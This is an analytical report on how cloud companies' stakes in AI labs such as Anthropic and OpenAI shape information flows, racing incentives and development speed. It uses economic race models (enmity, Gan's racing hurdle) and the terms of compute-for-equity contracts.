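A cloud provider that hosts a lab learns the scale and timing of the lab's work. It has to know how many chips the lab has reserved, from what date and for how long, because it must install them and bill for them. It can guess from a large new reservation that a training run is coming, even if it never sees the model or the data. FTC staff quote a document in which one cloud company called its partnership a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure".

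Chip planning gives an even earlier view of a lab's plans, because designing a chip takes years and a lab that helps has to describe the systems it expects to run on it. Anthropic, for example, works with Amazon's chip division on future generations of its Trainium chips. The collaboration has a legitimate purpose, and one company in the FTC study estimated that joint design had given the cloud partner better performance for the price. But a request for more memory or faster connections can reveal something about the design of a future model.

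When customers buy Claude through a cloud account, the cloud provider can see how much they use and what they pay. Anthropic says in its prospectus that these arrangements give its partners "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms across the platforms they operate". A provider can compare that information with sales of its own models and see which products are worth copying or undercutting. The provider gets this information whether or not it owns shares in the lab. In 2024, Microsoft's catalogue contained nearly 1,700 models, but the company had invested in few of their developers.

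Licences can give an investor access to a lab's technology, and Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology is the best-known example. FTC staff found that multiple partnerships gave cloud companies access to some of the labs' core technology, such as models, training methods or source code, sometimes with rights to test or sell it. One early list of possible joint work included sharing "pretraining algorithmic insights". A training method could save a competitor months of experiments that a revenue figure would only show to have been worthwhile.

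Investor reports contain financial results, forecasts and sometimes plans. One cloud company saw weekly revenue trends and customer updates from its partner, and at least one contract required the lab to share financial and performance information. Going public reduces the information advantage of a lab's existing investors, because the lab must publish regular accounts and private information rights usually end. Anthropic's cloud partners, though, will still see usage before other investors see quarterly sales.

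Selling a stake would end the seller's access to investor reports and, if the contracts were linked, perhaps also end the licence. Hosting, chip planning and reselling would continue and would still provide information. A regulator worried mainly about information may therefore achieve little by forcing a sale.

### What contracts permit and what companies did

Anthropic also warns that partners may gain insight into its operations that could inform their competing work, and calls the resulting conflicts of interest "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". A company has good reason to list every plausible risk in a prospectus, because shareholders may sue over one it leaves out. The warning is strong evidence that the partners have access, but it doesn't establish that anyone misused that access.

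Showing that information changed the race would require evidence that it reached the people building or funding the rival models, and that they worked differently because of it. The FTC documents provide some of this evidence. One cloud company had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them. It wrote that this could "accelerate our development efforts". Another document described the risk of cloud companies "cloning" their partners' research. At least one cloud company used data on the popularity of its own and other developers' models to make business decisions.

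The first of these is the most relevant to racing, because the company expected the information to make it faster. But staff reported only a plan, not whether the company carried it out or how much time it saved.

The same documents contain some evidence of restraint. Executives at one cloud company agreed in a meeting that it made no sense to "double-spend" on generative AI when they had already invested in a lab. This resembles the effect in the two-firm example, although the executives were avoiding duplicate costs rather than protecting the value of their shares. It is also weak evidence of lasting restraint, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft all went on to develop their own models.

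A cloud company also described its partnerships as a "bridge" until its own model became competitive. If that was typical, an investor might hold back while it learns from the lab and speed up once it no longer needs the help. Anyone who looked only at the first year of a partnership would then overestimate the investor's restraint.

### How firewalls work and fail

A firewall is a set of rules and technical barriers that stops information held by one part of a company from reaching another. Amazon's cloud staff need to know how many chips Anthropic wants next spring, for instance, but the staff who build Nova don't.

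A good firewall starts with a contract that limits use of the information to a stated purpose, such as running the service. The company then lists the employees who may see the information, restricts access to the files and records who opens them. If planners elsewhere in the company need a forecast, a separate team can combine several customers' orders and pass on only the total. Employees who have seen a lab's technical plans wait for a period before joining a competing project.

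These protections are weakest at the top of the company. Someone has to divide money and chips between the cloud business and the company's own models, and that person may need to know what both sides expect. The Fable episode shows how quickly a finding can reach a chief executive when it seems important. That finding concerned a released model and had an obvious security purpose, so this was not a firewall failure. But a chief executive can't forget what he has learned when he next considers the budget for Nova.

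Combining labs' figures doesn't always hide an individual lab's plans. If one lab places most of the orders for a particular chip, the total reveals its plans almost as well as its own forecast would. Launch dates are also hard to hide from the cloud company under a parity agreement, because the company needs time to install and test the model before release. Engineers who have worked inside a lab are a harder problem, because they remember which experiments failed and can avoid repeating them without copying any files.

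Separate teams may also share one strategy. At least one company in the FTC study had said publicly that different teams handled its investment and its cloud agreement with the lab. The documents suggested that multiple companies saw investments and cloud commitments as linked, and one listed a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for a partnership. In a blog post about the study, FTC staff left open how cloud companies share information between their investment, cloud and AI teams. Without access to the investor's records, a lab can't easily check whether a firewall has worked.

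Even a perfect firewall would not change the financial incentive. Amazon's executives can look up Anthropic's share price and, from that alone, estimate how much Amazon would lose if Nova took Claude's customers.

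## Calculating how a stake changes the incentive to race

Economists who study partial ownership usually assume that a passive owner maximises its own profit plus its share of the rival's. An owner with a 20 percent stake therefore gives the rival's profit a weight λ of 0.2, as in the earlier two-firm example, while the rival still counts only its own profit.

Reynolds and Snapp (1986) showed in *The competitive effects of partial equity interests and joint ventures* that competitors with stakes in one another produce less in total. Suppose firms A and B sell the same product, have no costs, and face a price of 100 minus the total number of units they sell. Without a stake, each sells 33 units at a price of 33. If A buys 20 percent of B, A cuts its sales to 29, because every extra unit it sells also lowers the price that B receives. B raises its own sales to 36. Total sales fall from 67 to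 64, and the price rises to 36.

B still follows the same rule for choosing its output, but it produces more because A produces less. In a race, the equivalent question is whether a rival speeds up when the owner of the stake slows down.

An investor's share of a rival's profits may also not match its control over the rival's decisions. Salop and O'Brien (2000), in *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership*, analysed the two separately. They found that an owner with control but only part of the profits can harm competition more than a full merger would, because it can hold back the rival's product to help its own while other shareholders bear most of the loss. An investor in that position could delay a rival lab's models. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, so a financial interest without control is the better starting point for analysing them.

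### Enmity between racing teams

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which a team can win by cutting safety. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.6, its AI works with probability 0.6 and causes a disaster with probability 0.4. When μ is large, capability mostly decides the race, and a team gains little by cutting safety.

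In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster, while at e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins. A stake lowers enmity. A team that would otherwise get nothing from a rival's success gets 0.2 with a 20 percent stake, so its enmity falls from 1 to 0.8.

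If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of n teams wins with probability 1/n. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival with the same safety level s is worth se, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The expected loss is ε/n, the added risk of disaster ε times the 1/n chance that the team would have won anyway. The gain equals the loss when s = μ/(en), so lower enmity e means more safety. With two teams and μ = 1, reducing enmity from 1 to 0.8 on both sides raises safety from 0.5 to 0.625.

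Knowing more about capabilities changes the result. The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to two teams, with and without a 20 percent stake in each other.

| What the teams know | μ = 1, no stakes | μ = 1, 20% stakes | μ = 2, no stakes | μ = 2, 20% stakes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 38% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own only | 67% | 63% | 33% | 27% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 59% | 42% | 35% |

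The percentages are probabilities of disaster. Stakes lower them in every row except where the risk is already zero, but a stake may also reveal a rival's capability. If teams that knew only their own capability exchange stakes and learn each other's, the risk falls from 67 to 59 percent when μ is 1. When μ is 2, it rises from 33 to 35 percent, because the added information raises the risk more than the lower enmity reduces it.

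Information about a rival's capability can be harmful because it can reveal a close race. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks only if it is weak, and a weak team seldom wins. When teams know each other's capability, two strong teams that are nearly level will both cut safety.

It also matters which team holds the stake. Suppose everyone's capability is known and the leader, at safety level s, is ahead by a gap Δ. To draw level, the second team must drop its safety level to s − Δ. It would then get at most s − Δ by winning, compared with (1 − e)s by letting the leader win, so it holds back as long as s is no more than Δ/e. With a gap of 0.4, the leader can maintain a safety level of up to 0.4 without being challenged if the second team has no stake in it, and up to 0.5 if the second team owns 20 percent of it.

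The e in that condition is the second team's enmity, not the leader's. If the second team owns a stake in the leader, the leader can therefore become more careful, even though it holds no stake itself. If the leader owned a stake in the second team, the limit would not change.

### When knowing about a rival helps

Teams in that model choose their safety level once and can't respond to what they see. If labs can change speed as they go, information about a rival may help them slow down together.

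*Cooperating against Catastrophe* includes a version in which each firm's newest technology stays hidden for a fixed time before release. Two firms try to advance only as fast as safety does. If one secretly goes at full speed, the other finds out only when the hidden work is released. If safety advances at half of full speed and the delay is six months, the cheating firm gains three months of full-speed progress on its rival before the rival can react, and it keeps that lead.

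The delay before a firm can see its rival's work matters most when the danger is moderate, because firms can then slow down together only if the delay is below a certain maximum. If the danger is too low, no firm will hold back however short the delay, and if it is high enough, firms can keep a slower pace at any delay. Letting an outside evaluator report on internal progress would shorten the delay.

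In an earlier model by the same economists, from *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), stopping is permanent and a rival learns of it only after a random delay. If news travels slowly enough, both firms may race until disaster is certain, because neither can count on a timely response to its own stop. But when news travels faster, a firm also loses less by waiting to see whether the other stops first. When each firm is only moderately confident that its rival is rational, a small improvement in detection can destroy an equilibrium in which both stop immediately, although a larger improvement restores it.

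What an investor learns about a rival lab can therefore affect how fast it moves. It could hurry if it learns that the lab is three weeks from matching the investor's best model, while evidence that the lab has kept to an agreed limit on training could let the investor keep to it too. Such evidence is useful only if a limit exists, and the main labs currently have no binding limit on speed.

A cloud company that invests in a lab also tends to see more of the lab's plans than the lab sees of the cloud company's. This makes it harder for the lab to cheat on a joint slowdown but leaves the investor free to cheat. A lab that knows this has less reason to slow down.

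Some experimental evidence suggests that people respond to a rival's choices. In Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants repeatedly chose between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half steps. They chose the unsafe move more often after their opponent had chosen it. Being behind also seemed to encourage it, though that result depended on which variables the regression included. Both findings were exploratory, and the data did not support the preregistered hypotheses. The participants were not running companies, and none had a share in the opponent's winnings.

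### What goes into Gan's racing hurdle

The enmity model gives the direction of the effect but no timescale. Gan expresses the incentive to race in months of delay, which makes it easier to see how much a stake of a given size might matter.

In his model, a lab's payoff is the product of three things:

- the chance that no lab causes a catastrophe, since a catastrophe at any of them wipes out all of their value;
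- a discount for the time the lab takes to arrive at the most advanced AI;
- the value of its ordinary business plus its chance of winning a commercial prize, multiplied by the size of that prize.

Arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning the prize but does not guarantee it. A one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5, so a lab one year ahead of both of its two rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with a third if all three were level.

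Let V be the cumulative hazard that one more month of delay removes when every lab waits. If one of N labs waits alone, it removes only V/N. The lab also gives up r, the value of arriving a month sooner, and some of its chance at the prize. It accepts the delay only if V is at least

Nr + κ(N−1)π

κ measures how much a head start improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of the labs' total value. Gan uses three labs, r = 0.25 percent a month, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5. The first term is 0.75 percent and the second is 7.5 percent, so the racing hurdle is 8.25 percent a month, which he rounds to 8.3. Under a common rule, all the labs wait together, so they remove the whole of V and none falls behind the others. The hurdle is then only r, or 0.25 percent a month.

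Most of the racing hurdle comes from the contest for the prize, which is what a share in a rival's winnings should weaken.

### Adding ownership to the hurdle

Gan's model does not include cross-investment. The extension below is this report's own, and it assumes that every lab gives each rival's payoff a weight of λ and that no lab is ahead.

Consider a lab deciding whether to arrive one month sooner.

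1. The extra speed adds V/N to the cumulative hazard. Without stakes, the lab counts only the damage to its own payoff. With them, it also counts λ of the damage to each of the other N−1 labs, so the cost becomes [1 + λ(N−1)]V/N.
2. Arriving sooner is worth r to the lab. The rivals' arrival dates don't change, so λ doesn't affect this gain.
3. The lab's better chance of the prize is worth κ(N−1)π/N. All of that comes from the rivals, and the lab now counts λ of what they lose. The net gain is (1−λ)κ(N−1)π/N.
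4. At the hurdle, the cost equals the two gains together. Multiplying both sides by N and dividing by 1 + λ(N−1) gives:

V = [Nr + (1−λ)κ(N−1)π] / [1 + λ(N−1)]

With λ = 0, this is Gan's racing hurdle. With λ = 1, each lab cares as much about its rivals' payoffs as its own, and the hurdle is r, the same as under a common rule.

At λ = 0.1, the hurdle falls from 8.25 to 6.25 percent a month. Sharing the prize would by itself reduce it to 7.5 percent. The remaining 1.25 points come from the larger denominator, because a lab with stakes in its rivals also loses money if a catastrophe destroys them. This second effect is easy to miss if one thinks of a stake only as insurance against losing.

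The hurdle halves when the profit weight λ is about 0.26, which would take very large holdings. When three labs all own parts of one another, each stake also brings an indirect interest in the others, so λ is a little higher than the direct stake. Each lab would still need about 21 percent of each of the other two, so rivals would own around 42 percent of every lab.

Gan's results for other cases can be used to translate these hurdles into time. He varied the number of labs and the strength of the contest, and some of his cases have the same hurdles as the extended formula. The table matches those cases to the formula's hurdles.

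| Profit weight λ between every pair | Hurdle (% a month) | Compute spent on capability research | Months to the most advanced AI | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 8.25 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| 0.07 | 6.8 | 25% | 22 | 66% |
| 0.19 | 5.0 | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| 0.23 | 4.5 | 8% | 29 | 49% |
| 0.42 | 2.75 | 3% | About 37 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

Even small mutual stakes have a sizeable effect in this model, partly because labs' compute keeps growing, so they can halve their research and arrive only four months later. The matching also relies on small changes of pace. Gan checked whether large changes would be profitable in his own cases, but nobody has checked this for the extended formula.

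### A stake that runs one way

The table describes mutual stakes, whereas the actual ones run from a cloud company to a lab.

Suppose one of three level labs owns a share λ of one other. It counts the damage a catastrophe would do to that lab, which multiplies its cost by 1 + λ. Half of any prize it wins comes from the lab it partly owns and half from the third lab, so the stake offsets only part of its gain. Its hurdle is

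[Nr + κπ(N−1−λ)] / (1+λ)

Google's 13.4 percent stake in Anthropic gives a λ of 0.134 and a hurdle of about 6.8 percent a month, before any rival reacts. Amazon's as-converted stake in Anthropic is 23.6 percent, which gives a hurdle of 6.0 percent a month. Amazon also owns about 5 percent of OpenAI. If Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI were the three labs, the combined weight of Amazon's stakes would be 0.286 and its hurdle would be about 5.6 percent a month.

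The stake would have only a small effect on the race as a whole, because the other two labs still have hurdles of 8.25. With Google's stake, the holder would cut its research from half of its compute to a little under a quarter and arrive four or five months later. If its rivals kept the same pace and still arrived after 18 months, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 72 percent.

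The rivals might not keep the same pace. In Gan's model, when one lab slows down slightly, the others also slow down if the prize is large compared with their ordinary business, and speed up if the prize is small. His chosen numbers fall exactly on the boundary between these cases, so the others don't respond to a small change. When one lab cuts its research much further, to 10 percent of its compute, the others cut theirs from 50 to 46 percent and the risk falls to 68 percent.

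Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic about this response. They find that competitors should slow down when one company can convincingly commit to being more cautious, according to a summary from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026). But a stake is a fairly weak commitment, since the owner can sell it or decide that winning is worth the loss.

The number of labs can matter more than the stake. With Gan's values for the prize and the contest, the hurdle is 5.0 percent for two labs, 8.3 percent for three and 10.6 percent for four. If an investment kept a third lab from closing, a 13.4 percent stake would lower the investor's hurdle from 8.3 percent to about 6.8 percent, which is still above the 5.0 percent it would have faced with only two labs. The stake would restrain the investor, but the investment as a whole would have made all three labs race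 harder.

### How far to trust the numbers

The percentage change in the hurdle is more reliable than its level. In a race between three evenly matched labs, a one-way stake of 13.4 percent lowers the holder's hurdle by between 12 and 18 percent, whatever the values of r, κ and π. The reduction is 12 percent if there is no contest for the prize and 18 percent if the contest is all that matters. Mutual weights of 0.1 lower every lab's hurdle by between 17 and 25 percent.

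The effect on pace is much less certain, because Gan fitted the strength of the contest to an assumed racing speed. If the contest were twice as decisive, his labs would put 95 percent of their compute into research, the most the model allows. A 13.4 percent stake would then lower the holder's hurdle from about 15.8 to 13.0, but the holder would still race at that limit. His method also fails if the period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months. With a nine-month period, a lab does best by either almost stopping or going as fast as it can, so a small change in incentives might have no effect or might switch the lab from one extreme to the other.

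Real labs don't have equal chances of winning either. Suppose the holder has a 10 percent chance of the prize, the lab it partly owns has 70 percent and a third lab has 20 percent. The same 13.4 percent stake lowers the holder's hurdle by about a third, from 5.4 to 3.7, because the stake's expected payoff is large compared with what the holder is likely to earn from its own work. If the holder has the 70 percent chance and the lab it partly owns has 10 percent, the hurdle falls by less than a tenth.

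The stake restrains a laggard most, which weakens the case that cross-investment makes AI safer, because slowing a laggard may do little good. Gan divides the danger equally among the labs, so any lab's delay helps. But in both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, only the most advanced firm's technology creates danger, so slowing a laggard would not change the risk unless the leader responded. The enmity model suggests that the leader might take more care once the laggard is less likely to catch up. If Amazon's Nova models are well behind Claude, this indirect effect is probably the main way Amazon's stake could reduce risk.

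The formulas also treat the prize as money. A founder may want to be the person who decides how powerful AI is used, or may simply want to win, and shares in a rival provide neither. If the whole prize were non-financial, mutual weights of 0.1 would lower the hurdle only to 7.5 instead of 6.25. That smaller reduction would come from the labs' interest in keeping their rivals' ordinary businesses from being destroyed.

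Managers must also take the stake into account for it to change their incentives. The people running an AI division may have bonuses that depend on its models, while gains on the rival's shares appear elsewhere in the company's accounts. If Google's decision-makers counted only half of its 13.4 percent stake, the hurdle would be about 7.5 instead of 6.8. A chief executive who allocates compute across the whole company is more likely than the head of the model team to count the full stake.

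Economists have argued over this for ordinary markets. Dubrow argued that practical complications greatly reduce, or even remove, a passive owner's incentive to compete less hard. Salop and O'Brien (2001) replied in *The Competitive Effects of Passive Minority Equity Interests* with their own view of how to account for those complications. For a racing estimate, it is sensible to calculate the hurdle at the full stake and again at zero. If the conclusion changes, evidence is needed about how the company makes its decisions, such as who sets the research budget and what determines their pay.

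### Collusion and shared research

Weaker rivalry also has drawbacks. Companies that own parts of one another may find it easier to collude, because breaking an agreement lowers the value of a company's shares in the others. *Partial cross ownership and tacit collusion* (Gilo, Moshe and Spiegel, 2006) found that in a market where firms compete on price, a larger stake in a rival never makes collusion harder and sometimes makes it easier. But a part-owner also loses more by punishing a rival that breaks an agreement, and *Collusive behavior and partial ownership of rivals* (Malueg, 1992) showed that this can make the agreement less stable.

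Both effects could apply to an understanding about pace. A lab with a stake in its rival has less to gain by secretly speeding up, and is less willing to respond with an all-out race if the rival does. But a stable understanding might instead let labs raise prices, or spend less on safety features that customers would otherwise have made them compete on. Askell and colleagues note that customers who can judge a product's safety give companies a reason to invest in it. That reason is weaker for a company that owns part of its competitor, because it loses less when those customers switch to the competitor.

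Stakes can also make a company do more research. Labs learn from each other's papers and products and hire each other's staff, so some of the benefit of any advance goes to rivals. Suppose a project would cost a lab 9 and earn it 6, while the ideas that leak out would earn a rival 20. Without a stake in the rival, the lab won't fund the project. With a 20 percent stake, it gets another 4, which brings its return to 10, so it goes ahead.

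López and Vives (2019), in *Overlapping Ownership, R&D Spillovers, and Antitrust Policy*, found this effect in a model of firms that do research to cut their costs. More overlapping ownership leads to more research when enough of the benefit leaks to competitors, and to less when little leaks.

Their firms face no shared risk of catastrophe, which makes a large difference. In Gan's model, leaked research weakens the contest, because a lab can't get far ahead if its rivals learn what it knows. If every lab published every advance immediately, the hurdle would be 0.25 percent with or without stakes. But Gan's labs are paid only at the end of the race, while real labs earn money from each new AI model. A part-owner therefore shares in its rival's earnings from leaked ideas years before any final prize, so a stake is most likely to speed up research that mainly helps a rival earn more.

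## Adding the effect of compute-for-equity deals

Owning a stake in a rival changes a company's incentives. Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic also came with contracts for chips, which affect how fast Anthropic can develop AI. Judging the deals as a whole requires measuring both effects in the same unit, such as months of development time gained or lost.

### Following the money through one deal

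In April 2026 Amazon invested $5 billion in Anthropic and offered up to $20 billion more. Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion over ten years on up to five gigawatts of Amazon's computing capacity, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). Gigawatts measure the electricity a data centre can draw, which roughly tracks how many chips it can run.

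The money moves in stages:

1. Amazon buys new shares, so its cash goes to Anthropic and not to earlier shareholders.
2. Amazon builds data centres and fills them with its own Trainium chips. It expected to have nearly one gigawatt of the two latest versions running by the end of 2026, according to The Next Web's *Amazon puts up to $25 billion more into Anthropic* (2026).
3. Anthropic pays for the capacity as Amazon delivers it, and Amazon books the payments as cloud revenue. At an average of $11 billion a year, Anthropic pays back the equivalent of the first $5 billion in five and a half months.
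4. Anthropic uses the chips to train Claude and serve customers. Some customers buy Claude through their Amazon accounts, and Amazon keeps a fee.
5. Growing sales raise Anthropic's valuation, and Amazon records a gain on its shares. Its gains on privately held companies came to $62.9 billion between January and September 2026, and Anthropic accounted for most of that, as Lichtenberg reported.

Critics call this circular because Amazon earns revenue from a customer it funds, but the investments cover a fairly small part of Anthropic's payments. Amazon has invested about $18 billion, or 16 percent of the minimum that Anthropic must pay it. Amazon and Google together have invested about $51 billion, or 22 percent of what Anthropic owes them. The rest has to come from Anthropic's customers and other investors.

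The larger problem is that Amazon's gains all depend on demand for Claude. If that demand collapsed, Amazon could lose cloud revenue, resale fees and the value of its Anthropic shares at the same time. Anthropic's commitment equals about 19 percent of the cloud orders that Amazon has yet to fulfil, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

### What Anthropic owes and what it gets

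Anthropic has take-or-pay commitments to three cloud companies that are also shareholders.

| Supplier | Minimum payment | Period | Average a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | $121.3bn | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5bn |
| Amazon | $110.0bn | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0bn |
| Microsoft | $44.9bn | November 2026 to mid-2033 | $6.7bn |

If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it pays the difference, with some exceptions. It can end any of the three contracts only if the supplier commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it, though it can also cancel any capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered. On top of the Google minimum, Anthropic expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for more of Google's chips (TPUs) between 2028 and 2031.

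Funding from the suppliers also has conditions. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) describes a Google facility of up to $20 billion. Google has since used half of it to buy shares at the listing. Google can defer funding if Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months misses a target. Anthropic has said it has historically exceeded the targets.

Amazon's remaining $15 billion depends on compute capacity instead of revenue. Anthropic can draw the money in $5 billion steps as it reaches milestones for the amount of compute under its contracts with Amazon. It can't reach these milestones alone, because Amazon has to build the capacity.

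Broadcom's arrangement is the most unusual. Broadcom turns Google's TPU designs into chips that a factory can make, and it leases equipment to an Anthropic subsidiary. Under a March 2026 agreement, Anthropic can pay the rent with up to $42 billion of notes, which are promises to pay later. Anthropic receives no cash, so it can use the notes only for the chips.

Rijo found that the notes carry 9 percent interest, or 13 percent if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a breach period. Broadcom adds the interest to the debt every quarter. If Anthropic left $1 billion of rent unpaid for five years, it would owe $1.56 billion at the lower rate and $1.90 billion at the higher one.

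### The bills beside the revenue

The three cloud minimums average about $34 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, or $67.8 billion at an annual rate, so the minimums come to about half of its revenue.

That average understates the burden, because the three minimums are less than a third of Anthropic's total commitments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) puts $451.6 billion of the total before the end of 2030, including $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 2026. After those twelve months, Anthropic would therefore owe an average of about $117 billion a year through 2030, which is 1.7 times its annualized third-quarter revenue.

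Revenue grew by 47 percent in the third quarter, and two more quarters like that would take it well past $117 billion a year. But the compute bill grew by 77 percent in the same quarter, to $9.9 billion. Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments before the listing, so it can easily pay for the next twelve months, but paying for later years depends on uncertain growth.

### How the OpenAI deals changed

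OpenAI's deals with chip companies have changed a good deal since the companies announced them.

| Supplier and deal | First version | Position in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia, investment | Up to $100bn, alongside at least 10 gigawatts (September 2025) | $30bn of shares |
| Nvidia, support for an Ohio data centre | $250bn guarantee under discussion (July 2026) | Up to $105bn for the first phase |
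| AMD, chips and warrant | 6 gigawatts; a warrant for up to 160m AMD shares (October 2025) | Deliveries have begun |

Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026) points out that the $100 billion was only a letter of intent. Nvidia's proposed guarantee also shrank, from $250 billion to under $120 billion in three weeks. Dina's *Nvidia OpenAI backstop halved as 13F reveals its stakes* (2026) links this cut to investors' worries about Nvidia's own risk, since its shares had fallen 5 percent after the first report. Days later, Nvidia agreed to support the project with up to $105 billion, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026). OpenAI secured up to about eight gigawatts from the project, but the first 0.8 gigawatts will not arrive until 2028.

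Guaranteeing OpenAI's rent gives Nvidia different incentives from owning OpenAI shares. OpenAI has no investment-grade credit rating, so lenders wanted Nvidia to promise to pay the rent if OpenAI couldn't. Nvidia sells more chips if the campus goes ahead. The guarantee also gives it a reason to want OpenAI to earn enough to cover the rent, but it doesn't bring Nvidia any more money if OpenAI becomes enormously valuable.

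In AMD's deal, the supplier instead gives its own shares to the customer. OpenAI's warrant lets it buy AMD shares for one cent each, so it gets the stock almost free in exchange for chip orders. *AMD:s AI-avtal kostar över en miljard dollar* (Colliander, 2026) reports that AMD recorded a cost of $1.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026 for its warrants to OpenAI and Meta, as deliveries began.

Most of the six gigawatts is still to come. In November OpenAI booked 457 megawatts of AMD-powered capacity from TensorWave, a specialist cloud company. That equals about 8 percent of the plan, but TensorWave had only 35 megawatts installed at the time, according to Nexithon Technologies' *TensorWave's 457 MW Is About 8% of the OpenAI-AMD Plan* (2026).

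AMD took the more familiar role of investor in its deal with Anthropic. James (2026) reported in *AMD to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of Instinct MI450 GPUs* that AMD agreed to supply two gigawatts of GPUs and invest up to $5 billion, with the first gigawatt due in the first half of 2027.

The dates when chips start running matter more for estimates of speed than the announced sums. A guarantee for a campus that opens in 2028 doesn't help OpenAI train a model in 2027, although it may let OpenAI plan a larger model afterwards.

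### What pushes the lab to go faster

The extra compute is the most direct pressure, and the size of its effect is worked out below. The contracts add others.

Once a lab has promised to pay for chips, leaving them idle saves nothing. Suppose a lab rents chips for $100 million a month, and a month-long training run on them would bring in $60 million. If the lab could return the chips and stop paying, it would lose $40 million by doing the run instead. Under a take-or-pay contract, it owes the $100 million whether or not it uses the chips, so doing the run leaves it $60 million better off than leaving them idle. The run is then the more profitable choice unless customers would pay more than $60 million to use the same chips.

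The bills also make revenue more urgent. Anthropic told investors that it must "grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). About 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay by usage, many of whom can cut back or leave at short notice. In June it had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, far less than the $70.7 billion of bills due in the year from September.

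A lab could keep those customers by offering a better model, but it could also lower its prices or move chips from research to serving customers, which would bring in money without making its models more capable. Fixed bills therefore give labs a stronger incentive to sell AI than to advance it, though the two often go together.

Revenue targets can affect release dates. If a new model would add $1 billion a month to sales, releasing it three months before the end of the twelve-month period would add $3 billion towards the target, compared with $1 billion if it were released one month before. A lab that expected to miss the target by $2 billion would have a reason to give up two months of testing. Anthropic now has little reason to do this because it has only $10 billion of Google's money left to draw.

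Suppliers need demand as well. Analysts at the bank Mizuho estimated that Broadcom would earn $21 billion from Anthropic in 2026 and $42 billion in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware. A supplier that has built capacity for one lab loses money if that lab slows down. Amazon has a financial reason to hold back its own Nova models, but also one to keep Anthropic's chips in use.

The contracts also raise the cost of a pause. Anthropic's commitments for the next year average nearly $18 billion a quarter, most of it for compute, and halting training wouldn't reduce them. A pause would cost less if Anthropic could use the chips to serve customers. When demand exceeds capacity, a lab might lose very little by pausing training for a few months.

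### What can slow the lab down

A lab that rents its compute can move only as fast as its suppliers deliver it. Microsoft told investors in October that some of the chips it rents from other companies were arriving late, as Sean reported. Anthropic has the right to cancel undelivered capacity, which would save it money but leave it without those chips.

A cloud company can also keep chips for itself. Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs, so it can't use the TPUs it rents to Anthropic for Gemini. Renting them out is more attractive because Google earns money from the rental and owns part of Anthropic, but it might keep the chips if it thought they would determine which lab got ahead.

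This kind of rationing is more effective against a lab that depends on one supplier, because the lab needs time to adapt its software to different chips. Anthropic has spread its orders across Amazon, Google, Microsoft, AMD and SpaceX, so no single supplier can easily stop it.

SpaceX could abruptly slow Anthropic down. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX nearly $45 billion over three years, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). By October, the two companies had expanded the deal to as much as $120.5 billion, or about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running. Either side can end the agreements on 90 days' notice after the first months of 2027. SpaceX, which owns xAI, could then take back a large block of Anthropic's compute within three months without owning any of its shares.

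Sales through an investor's cloud give the investor another form of influence. Cloud marketplaces brought in 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026), and 44 percent over the first nine months. That implies about 40 percent in the third quarter, so Anthropic may be becoming less dependent on these marketplaces. The fees it pays them rose by $2.7 billion in the first half, and much of that money goes to companies that build competing models.

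A cloud company that owns shares in Anthropic could steer customers towards its own models, which would leave Anthropic less money for research. But the company would lose resale fees and some of the value of those shares, so it would have to expect a large gain from its own models.

### Comparing months gained and lost

Gan's model gives a rough idea of how more compute affects speed. In his scenario, racing labs take 18 months to reach the most advanced AI.

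Research capacity in the model grows with the square root of compute, so four times as many chips make research only twice as fast. Capacity also doubles every year as labs install more chips. The research a lab completes in T months is therefore proportional to 2^(T/12) − 1, which is 1.828 after 18 months. If a lab has m times as much compute throughout and spends the same share of it on research, it finishes when √m × (2^(T/12) − 1) reaches 1.828. Rearranging gives

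T = 12 × log₂(1 + 1.828/√m)

With twice the compute, m is 2 and T is 14.4 months. Doubling a lab's compute saves it 3.6 months.

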